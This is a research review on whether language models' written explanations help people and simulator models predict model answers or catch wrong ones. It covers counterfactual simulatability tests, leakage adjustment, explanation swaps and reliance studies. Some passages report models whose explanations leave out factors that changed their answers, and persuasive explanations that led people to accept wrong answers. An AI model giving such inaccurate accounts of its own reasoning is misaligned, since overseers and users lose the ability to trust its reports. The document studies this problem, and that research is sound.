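The explanations so far were mostly highlights, rules and examples. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* extended counterfactual tests to the written explanations of language models. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The test compares this expectation with the model's actual answer.

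The experiment used yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write ten related questions that the explanation might help people answer.
3. Three people judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each related question.
4. The researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual answers.

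People could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, if the explanation says that omnivores can use chopsticks, it implies that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. If an explanation implied no answer, the question didn't count. Precision is then the share of the remaining predictions that were correct:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which people could infer an answer

Writing explanations before answering made no clear difference to their precision. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before answering and 84% afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored 77% both ways.

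One of GPT-4's failures shows how a good task explanation can mislead. GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. From this, people would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The facts in its explanation were correct and relevant to the original question, but they didn't determine its answer to the next one.

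A precision of about 80% doesn't mean that the explanations taught people much. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations, and people could skip questions that the explanation didn't settle, which Hase and Bansal's design doesn't allow. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, people who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers nearly as well without reading the explanations.

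To check that the content of an explanation matters, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it argue for the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that people followed the explanations, but not that the normal explanations described how the model decided. A correct argument from an encyclopedia would also lead people to the right answer, which is usually the model's answer.

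The experiment also compared precision with plausibility. People rated how convincing four explanations of each answer were, and the ratings had almost no correlation (0.012) with how good the resulting predictions were. Different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so disagreement between raters can't account for the result. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make the models more predictable.

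### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in confidence

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison in January 2026. Their 28 volunteers, all university students, predicted GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions, first without and then with an explanation that GPT-4 had written. They were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong, and they had to choose yes or no every time.

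Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The results varied with how Hong and Roth had changed the questions:

| Type of change | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **New question written by GPT-3.5** | 56% | 54% |
| **New question written by GPT-4** | 46% | 47% |
| **New question written by Llama 3.3** | 58% | 58% |
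| **An assumption reversed** | 36% | 40% |
| **A relevant fact added** | 76% | 82% |
| **A key term replaced** | 76% | 80% |
| **"All" changed to "some", or similar** | 82% | 84% |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, chance would often produce a difference of that size. Explanations came only in the later phase, so practice may also have contributed. People's confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Relying on that confidence would be a problem, because they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

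According to the volunteers' notes, one explanation helped because it mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A volunteer used this to predict how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether US students are guaranteed lunch at school. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they didn't cover. For example, an explanation that something was possible "if all conditions align" didn't help a volunteer whose question had changed the conditions.

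Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs. One volunteer wrongly inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison seemed relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's answer about the police.

Language models that made the same kind of prediction appeared to benefit much more. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, by about 15. But unlike the volunteers, these judges could decline to answer, and Hong and Roth counted that as a mistake. When GPT-4 had written both the changed questions and step-by-step explanations, most of GPT-3.5's gain came from answering more often. It answered 57% of the questions without the explanations and 91% with them. Its overall score rose from 48% to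 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%.

The language models weren't close substitutes for people either. On questions that both had answered, a model's prediction matched the volunteer's about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

### The missing comparison between human and model explanations

None of these experiments gave people human rationales for the gold label and then scored them on predicting a model's outputs. A search found no experiment that did, though one may exist. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether a task explanation can replace a model explanation.

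Such an experiment could ask three groups to predict the model's answers to balanced questions from e-SNLI. One group would read the workers' rationales, another the model's self-explanations, and the third nothing. People who already understand the task should gain little from a rationale, and on questions the model gets wrong, it might make them more certain of the wrong prediction. If the self-explanations helped no more than the rationales, that would suggest they too mostly explain the task.

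Arora and colleagues mention a related experiment by Treviso and Martins in which people had to predict a model's output from explanations alone. Some types of explanation were useful, but such explanations can give the answer away, so success doesn't show that people could predict the model's next output.

The closest comparison between hand-written and machine-written explanations comes from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), in which people saw simulations of a robot getting stuck while trying to move an object. Participants had to name the cause and choose a solution. They had already seen the failure, so the study tested diagnosis rather than prediction.

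Das and colleagues first tested which information helps people most. Explanations that said the robot couldn't find an object were more useful when they added that the object was hidden from view. Including the robot's last completed step also helped. The researchers then trained a neural network to write explanations with both kinds of information and compared these with hand-scripted ones.

They recruited 45 people for this comparison and analysed the results of 41. Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the cause of a failure much better than no explanation did, with no significant difference between the two. The groups had only 12 to 15 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The two groups given explanations also read nearly the same sentences, because the network had learned from explanations in the same scripted form and, in a separate test,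 reproduced the expected wording exactly about 82% of the time.

Both kinds of explanation were about the robot, so the experiment compared ways of writing a model explanation. A task explanation might have been that the robot has to find a milk carton before picking it up, which is true but would not have explained why this robot had stopped.

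## Experiments in which a language model predicts another model's answers

Researchers who use language models as simulators can collect hundreds of thousands of predictions, so they can measure effects too small to detect with Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers. They can also swap explanations between models to see how much of an explanation's value depends on which model wrote it.

### Explanations that give away the answer

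In 2020, Hase and colleagues ran an early test with a language model as the simulator. The simulator read an explanation for an answer and had to predict that same answer, which Hase and Bansal's experiment with people didn't allow. But the explanation may reveal the answer. Someone who reads "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" can guess that the label is contradiction without seeing either sentence or learning how the model chose the label.

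Their solution was to measure this leakage and adjust for it. They trained a copy of T5-Base to predict outputs from an input and an explanation, and randomly hid one or the other during training so that it could work with either alone. They then collected three predictions for each item: one from the input, one from the explanation and one from both. An explanation leaks if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is calculated in two steps:

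effect on one item = correct with input and explanation − correct with input alone

LAS = (average effect for leaking explanations + average effect for the others) ÷ 2

"Correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the effect on an item is −1, 0 or 1. Here is a made-up case with 100 explanations:

| | 80 leaking explanations | 20 other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct from the input alone** | 60 | 12 |
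| **Correct from the input and explanation** | 76 | 10 |
| **Average effect** | +20 points | −10 points |

Without adjustment, the explanations raise accuracy from 72% to 86%, a gain of 14 points. The adjusted score is (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5 points, because the 20 explanations that don't leak count as much as the 80 that do.

Two items from CoS-E show the extremes of the effect. When asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, a model answered "exhaustion" and explained, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." This explanation leaks the answer, and the simulator predicted correctly only when given it, so the effect is 1. Another question is about when people buy more products. The correct option is "economic boom", but the worker's whole explanation was "being able to use", copied from a wrong option. This explanation changed the simulator's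 prediction from correct to wrong, so the effect is −1.

By this measure, about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. But so much leakage makes the adjusted score for e-SNLI fragile, because half of the score depends on the 3% of rationales that don't leak.

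They scored the human rationales and four kinds of system, all built from T5. These are the adjusted scores in percentage points:

| Source of the explanations | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human rationales** | 14.73 | 4.31 |
| **Explains every option, then chooses one** | 10.32 | 6.74 |
| **Explains first, then chooses (Rajani and colleagues' design)** | 3.76 | 0.55 |
| **Explains the answer it has chosen (Camburu and colleagues' design)** | −1.31 | 4.34 |
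| **Explains and answers separately** | −7.07 | −15.83 |

With human rationales, the simulator had to predict the labels people had given, whereas with a system's explanations it had to predict that system's outputs. The score of 14.73 in the first row therefore means that the human rationales helped T5 find the human answer, which is what a task explanation should do. Although this score is about as high as the best system's, it doesn't show that the rationales would help anyone predict a model.

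The two targets differ whenever a model is wrong, and a rationale that leaks the gold label should then do harm.

Three of the researchers also acted as simulators for 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but the effects on individual items agreed much less (0.29). People predicted human labels better than T5 did, but T5 was better at predicting the models' outputs, by about 13 points on average. The models were also built from T5, so this may be an early sign that a simulator has an advantage when it resembles the model it predicts.

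Crowd workers' ratings didn't track the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone. An experimenter who relied on ratings would therefore tend to select explanations that make the answer obvious.

### How much a model's own explanations help

Mayne and colleagues dealt with leakage by asking about a different input from the one the model had explained. Six of their seven datasets consist of records about people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. A model read a short description, gave one of two answers and explained its answer. For the second input, the researchers picked another real record that differed from the first in no more than two features, such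 as age and cholesterol. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in their thirties who went through menopause after 40.

They tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 pairs in all, and averaged the results of five simulators. Because a simulator that is already accurate has little room to improve, they divided the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

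normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The simulators predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The normalised gain is (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347, so the simulators made about 35% fewer errors with the explanations.

All 18 models had positive gains overall, ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, one of the smaller models tested. Very small models gained the least, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend.

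Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a simulator would do if it always predicted a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated normalised gain was 78%, compared with the 36% they measured with explanations, so most of the remaining errors were avoidable in principle.

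On the datasets with known outcomes, only about 58% of the models' answers were right, so someone who knew every true outcome would still have predicted the models' answers badly. Explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 11.9 points when a model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were right less often, 57% of the time compared with 68%. Higher confidence therefore indicated that a model's explanation would be more useful for predicting its answer, but not that the answer was more likely to be right.

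Some results were much worse than the averages. The normalised gain was 43% for the diabetes records but only 6% for the car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%). The dilemma on which GPT-5.2 went against its own stated principle comes from this dataset.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 15% for the smallest Qwen model. The figures probably overstate the harm, because they include cases that the simulators would have got wrong anyway.

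In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status when it explained a prediction about income, but its prediction changed when those features did. This wasn't typical of the income dataset, where explanations were more likely to mislead simulators when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference on average. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant features than disclosing that they used sensitive ones.

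### Swapping the explanations

A model's explanation might help just because it is a sensible discussion of the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family, and the simulators came from other families as well. The table shows normalised gains, and its last column divides the second figure by the first:

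| Family of the predicted model | Own explanations | Other families' explanations | Shared portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| **Qwen 3** | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3** | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| **Claude 4.5** | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| **Gemma 3** | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |

For GPT-5, another model's explanation gave about 88% (31.7 ÷ 35.9) of the benefit of GPT-5's own. The remaining 12% amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in every 80.

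This advantage is small but probably real. It was statistically significant for all five families, and better writing by one family can't explain it. If GPT-5 wrote the clearest explanations, they would also be the best for predicting Claude, and Claude's own explanations would show a disadvantage. Some of the advantage may come from models reading their own chains of thought before they explain, but the Gemma models had no chains of thought to read, and their own explanations still had a slight advantage.

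In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that the person had joined only recently, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In a changed version of the record, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 switched its answer, as one would expect from its explanation. All five simulators predicted the switch when given GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

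The shared portion also depends on which model supplies the substitute explanations. Mayne and colleagues also swapped explanations only between these two models, with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.2's own explanations had a normalised gain of 31.6% and Claude's substitutes had 22.7%, so the shared portion was 72%.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) reports another kind of swap. It uses 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, and some questions have no answer in it. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters reasoned step by step and then answered the first question. GPT-5-mini, the simulator, predicted each model's answer to the second question, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched that answer exactly.

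Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24.0 points. When GPT-5-mini used the same reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average. The second gain is 76% of the first, and this shared portion looks much lower than the 88% for GPT-5.

But the two percentages answer different questions. Mayne and colleagues kept the predicted model the same and changed who wrote the explanation. The 18.2-point average keeps Llama as the writer and changes which model GPT-5-mini has to predict, and some models are harder to predict than others. The full results allow both comparisons:

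| Who wrote the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| **Mistral** | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| **Qwen** | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Comparing gains across a row can give an impossible result. Mistral's reasoning was more useful for predicting Llama and Qwen than for predicting Mistral, so its "shared portion" would be 111%, but a portion can't exceed 100%. The gains in the Mistral column are low whichever model wrote the reasoning.

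Reading down the columns is the fairer comparison, and it matches what Mayne and colleagues did. Each model's own reasoning is the most useful for predicting that model. The substitutes average 87% of its value for Llama, 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen, close to the 88 to 95% in the other experiment. The tasks and scoring differ so much that the close match may be partly luck. Mayne and colleagues also used only substitutes from models that had given the same answer, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* describes no such rule.

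### What the shared part contains

Another model may be able to supply about nine-tenths of an explanation's predictive value, but the share of the explanation that is about the task can be different. The two shares are closest in the reading test. According to the prompts reproduced in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini saw the questions and the first answer but not the passage. Reasoning that quoted the passage therefore gave GPT-5-mini facts that it needed and that all three models had already read.

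For example, one question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would find the question unanswerable. That fact is about the passage, so it would help predict the answers of any model that reads carefully.

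Another condition supports this interpretation. Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage, presented as the evidence Llama had relied on, raised accuracy by about 4.5 points. The sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer raised accuracy by 16.9 points, and short explanations that Llama wrote after answering raised it by only 3.2.

In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the simulators saw the full description of both cases, so explanations couldn't help by filling in missing facts. The order was also reversed, with the Qwen 3 models' final explanations more useful than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. Advice to read one instead of the other may therefore not carry over between tasks.

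Some of the benefit in Mayne and colleagues' experiment came from correcting a bias in the simulators, which expected models to change their answers too often. When a model had in fact kept its answer, the simulators wrongly predicted a change this often:

| Simulator | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 29.9% | 14.5% |
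| **GPT-5 mini** | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 17.2% | 11.8% |

A confident argument for an answer may persuade a simulator that the model will stick to that answer, whichever model wrote the argument. This would help the simulator without giving it knowledge about heart disease or income. A simple control would be to tell the simulators how often models change their answers and see how much of the gain disappears.

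Models may also share reasons, including bad ones. Without explanations, the simulators predicted between 64% and 75% of the models' answers, although few of those answers were right. This is partly because the simulators saw the model's answer to a similar case, but probably also because language models have similar ideas about who gets heart disease or leaves a job. If two models both wrongly assume that married employees rarely quit, an explanation from one will help a simulator predict the other's answers, even though it is a poor explanation of why employees quit.

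The swap test can therefore give a rough upper limit on how much of the value comes from information about the task. For GPT-5, that limit is 88%. The true figure could be much lower, because any reasons GPT-5 shares with Claude are still GPT-5's own.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also includes a test without explanations. The researchers trained a small student model to imitate Llama, either from Llama's answers alone or from its answers and reasoning. In the test, the student saw only the passage and the new question, so leakage can't explain the results. The student trained on reasoning matched Llama's answers 15.3 points more often than the one trained on answers alone. The same training improved imitation of Mistral by 3.3 points. But the student might have become better at reading comprehension in general, which would bring it closer to Llama wherever Llama is right.

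### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a simulator can score well without learning anything about the model. They used text classifiers that sorted film reviews, news stories, short biographies and messages expressing emotions. A simulator read some examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its labels for new texts. The classifier had labelled half of the new texts correctly and half wrongly.

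In the most basic condition, the simulators received only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, with none of the classifier's predictions. They still matched more than 70% of the classifier's labels on several datasets.

This is surprising because a simulator can score 70% only by predicting many of the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier labeled 50 of 100 texts correctly and 50 incorrectly. A simulator that always gives the correct label would match the classifier on the first 50 and none of the others, for a score of 50%. To reach 70%, it would have to match at least 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%. If it also fails to match the classifier's label on five of the correctly labeled texts, it would have to match 25 errors, or half.

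The simulators couldn't have learned these errors from the classifier, so they must have made the same mistakes independently. Presumably many of the texts are ambiguous or have doubtful gold labels. The experiments with people balanced right and wrong answers as a safeguard, but this is weaker when the simulator shares the classifier's mistakes. It works better for easy tasks such as labelling IMDB film reviews, where the simulators gave the correct label almost every time and so couldn't have matched many of the classifier's errors.

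Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations had little effect on the simulators' scores. They tried highlighted words, written rationales and lists of words describing the concepts a classifier had learned. Explanations produced small gains with three of the four simulators, most clearly when they used concepts, but tended to lower scores with Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the average score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with words like "Professor" and "Faculty" and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the average score was 71.2% with both.

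Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly did the classification themselves and made limited use of the explanations. They acknowledge that their results don't prove this, since the explanations might also have contained little useful information. The written rationales came from a small language model rather than from the classifiers, so they may have been little more than arguments for a label. The explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the researchers' suggestion, because a simulator that can't solve the task itself would depend more on the explanations.

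One way to block the shortcut is to replace the label names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, so that the simulator has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. But this again rewards explanations that leak the class names. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that gave only the hidden class name, such as "surgeon", as the concept for each anonymous label. It beat every real concept method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

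The shortcut doesn't invalidate Mayne and colleagues' positive results, because they subtracted what their simulators could already predict without explanations. But it makes the gain depend on the simulator. Their two strongest simulators predicted about 78 to 79% of answers correctly without explanations and gained around 5 percentage points with them. The three weaker ones started at 65 to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. The difference remains when the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, at about 23% for the stronger simulators and 33 to 36% for the weaker ones. Poché and colleagues tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and without reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, or they might need them even less.

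### When explanations made no difference

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) challenges the positive results most directly. It used prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations instead of records with a fixed list of features. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining code with a function that generates random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the number of responses with this mistake fell from 26 of 30 to one.

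The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A simulator used the conversation and a proposed edit to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Half of the edits did. The others weren't easy to dismiss, because the agent had selected them as promising enough to try.

Karvonen and colleagues found that simulator models predicted another model's answers no better when they read that model's own explanation of its behaviour than when they read the conversation alone. They tested explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B with five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

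The researchers then trained both Qwen models to write explanations based on the agent's findings. These explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but they were often wrong. Such an explanation could lead a strong simulator to abandon a good prediction, whereas a weak simulator had fewer good predictions to abandon.

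In a separate run with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the show was last, the model chose it in only four of 30. Fame is a sensible reason to choose a show, but a simulator that treated fame as the main reason would wrongly predict that the order didn't matter.

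Information from inside the model didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits to Gemma 3's prompts with and without three tools that describe Gemma 3's internal activity. It scored 0.81 both times, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tools usually picked up both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely the connection between them. The researchers checked one tool's output in 479 cases where the edit did change the behaviour, and it stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only three.

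The study also casts some doubt on the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits, training each on data about itself and on data about the other. A model trained on its own behaviour did no better than the other model trained on the same data. This suggests that the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found is limited or easily lost. It doesn't contradict their result, because the models here answered yes or no instead of writing explanations.

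### What could reconcile the results

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they got a null result where Mayne and colleagues found gains because the models had to explain different kinds of behaviour. That seems likely. A patient's record has about a dozen features, and an explanation usually includes the ones that mattered. The changed record differs in one or two of these features, so the explanation is often directly relevant to the prediction. In an ordinary conversation, almost anything could be the cause, including the name of a parameter or the order of a list. Karvonen and colleagues also deliberately chose unexpected behaviour, so the usual reasons for an answer were especially likely to be wrong.

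Mayne and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. The gain shrank as they changed more features at once, which made the new case less like the one the model had explained. It was also much smaller outside the medical and financial records. Besides the 6% for car dilemmas, they found normalised gains of 9% and 3% for two models on questions about social stereotypes.

The simulators' starting points also matter. Those in the conversation study could read the model's full response, and the strongest already predicted well from it, so an explanation had to add something they couldn't work out themselves. Poché and colleagues' simulators had a further disadvantage because they read explanations about other texts and had to infer a general rule from them before they could use them.

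These differences could explain why the results conflict even if all the results are correct, but nobody has varied the differences one at a time. The obvious experiment is to run Mayne and colleagues' swap test on Karvonen and colleagues' conversations, using the same simulators for both studies. If the results differ because of the kind of behaviour being predicted, explanations should help with ordinary answers and stop helping as the behaviour becomes stranger.

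The swap should also be tested with more substitutes. None of these experiments tested whether human rationales help a simulator predict a model's answers, and neither did the experiments with people. A plain statement that the model is confident would be another useful substitute, because it would show how much of the benefit comes from persuading simulators that the answer won't change.

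## Experiments on catching wrong answers

People who use a model's advice usually see its answer, so they have to decide whether to accept it, not predict it. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more of the right answers or fewer of the wrong ones.

### Measuring acceptance

Researchers can count how often people's final decisions are right (joint accuracy), how often people accept the model's right answers, and how often they accept its wrong ones. Joint accuracy alone can hide a problem. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and adding explanations makes people more willing to agree with it:

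| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **All answers accepted** | 68 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| **Joint accuracy** | 72% | 78% |

Joint accuracy rises by six points, but people catch only 6 errors instead of 12. Accepting every answer without reading anything would raise joint accuracy further, to 80%. If the test had 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, joint accuracy would fall from 67.5% to 60% at the same acceptance rates. The same explanations can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how often the model is right.

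For questions with more than two options, some experiments also measure recovery, which is how often people choose the right answer when the model is wrong.

Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer to judge people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. That is harder to measure, because it depends on what each person had reason to expect. Many experiments avoid the problem by using a model that is wrong on 40% or 50% of the questions, so that accepting every answer is a poor strategy.

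### Disguised features

According to Chen and colleagues' theorems, people need some knowledge of the task before an explanation of the model can help them spot its errors. To see what people do without that knowledge, the researchers asked 242 participants to judge from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 106 of the participants, they renamed the two facts "feature A" and "feature B". Everyone saw a prediction and a highlight on the fact that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers invented the predictions and highlights instead of using a real model, so that they could control how well these fitted people's intuitions.

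Participants who saw the disguised features agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, and the others agreed with 54.3%. Some of this gap follows from the design. Half of the predictions went against the common belief that education matters most for income, so anyone who followed that belief would have agreed half the time. People who saw only "feature A" could not apply this belief because they did not know which feature was education.

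Of the 136 participants who saw the real features, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. The researchers looked at how often these 70 people agreed with each kind of prediction. The table uses a 24-year-old with a master's degree as an example, but the percentages also include the reverse case, someone in their late forties with only a middle-school education:

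| Prediction | Highlighted reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **More than $50,000** | Education | 90.7% |
| **More than $50,000** | Age | 83.6% |
| **Less than $50,000** | Age | 25.0% |
| **Less than $50,000** | Education | 22.1% |

When the prediction was "more than $50,000", highlighting age instead of education lowered agreement by seven points. Some people apparently took this as a sign of a mistake, because youth is a strange reason to expect a high income. The difference is statistically significant, and only the explanation can account for it. Chen and colleagues note that the much lower agreement with "less than $50,000" shows little about explanations, because these participants would probably have rejected that prediction anyway.

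People therefore paid some attention to the reason but far more to the answer. The experiment can't show whether that attention helped them catch errors, because the profiles were fictional and had no right answers.

### Explanations that are obviously faulty

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether faulty explanations make people suspicious. In the experiment, 1,058 participants guessed the ages of people in photos. Most participants saw a model's guess first, and some also saw one of three heat maps. One map came from that model and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Another came from a different model trained to rely partly on the background. The third marked a random area near the edge of the photo. The guess always came from the same fairly accurate model, so the groups with maps differed only in the map they saw.

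| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| **Photo only** | 10.0 |
| **Model's guess** | 8.4 |
| **Guess and the model's own map** | 8.0 |
| **Guess and the background map** | 8.5 |
| **Guess and the random map** | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's guess helped participants, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Introducing the model as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, gave the same average error as showing the model's own map. The faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust, measured as the distance between a participant's guess and the model's, even on photos where the model's guess was poor. Participants rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 on average for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the model's own.

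One participant noticed that the AI seemed bad at recognising faces but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right. This was reasonable here, because the random map had nothing to do with how the model made its guess and the model was more accurate than people working alone. But the participant had no way to know this, and a model that did judge age from the wall behind someone would deserve less trust. The experiment also does not rule out that random maps moved people's guesses further from the model's, by up to about 1.5 years.

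### Arguments for wrong answers

A written argument may be harder to ignore than a heat map. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 1,626 people, using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with influential words highlighted. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time.

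The researchers couldn't find an automatic method that explained the LSAT answers well, so they wrote the explanations themselves. For correct options, they shortened the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most. For wrong options, they made up an argument in the same style. Participants therefore read human-written task explanations that appeared to come from the AI.

People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy further in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

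The book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but that only helps if they can find a better answer, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

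Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a larger effect with explanations that ChatGPT wrote. They gave 80 people claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers, and asked whether each was true. The version of ChatGPT they used, GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy on the claims that it judged correctly and on those that it judged wrongly:

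| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% |
| **ChatGPT's explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **Passages and explanation** | 87% | 43% |
| **ChatGPT's arguments for both sides** | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation agreed with it 65% of the time and were less accurate than people who saw no evidence. Overall, the explanations still raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. Wikipedia passages led to similar accuracy (73%), but people needed two and a half minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for an explanation.

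Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. But people who saw both sides didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, so part of the 14-point drop may have come from that rather than from reading a second argument.

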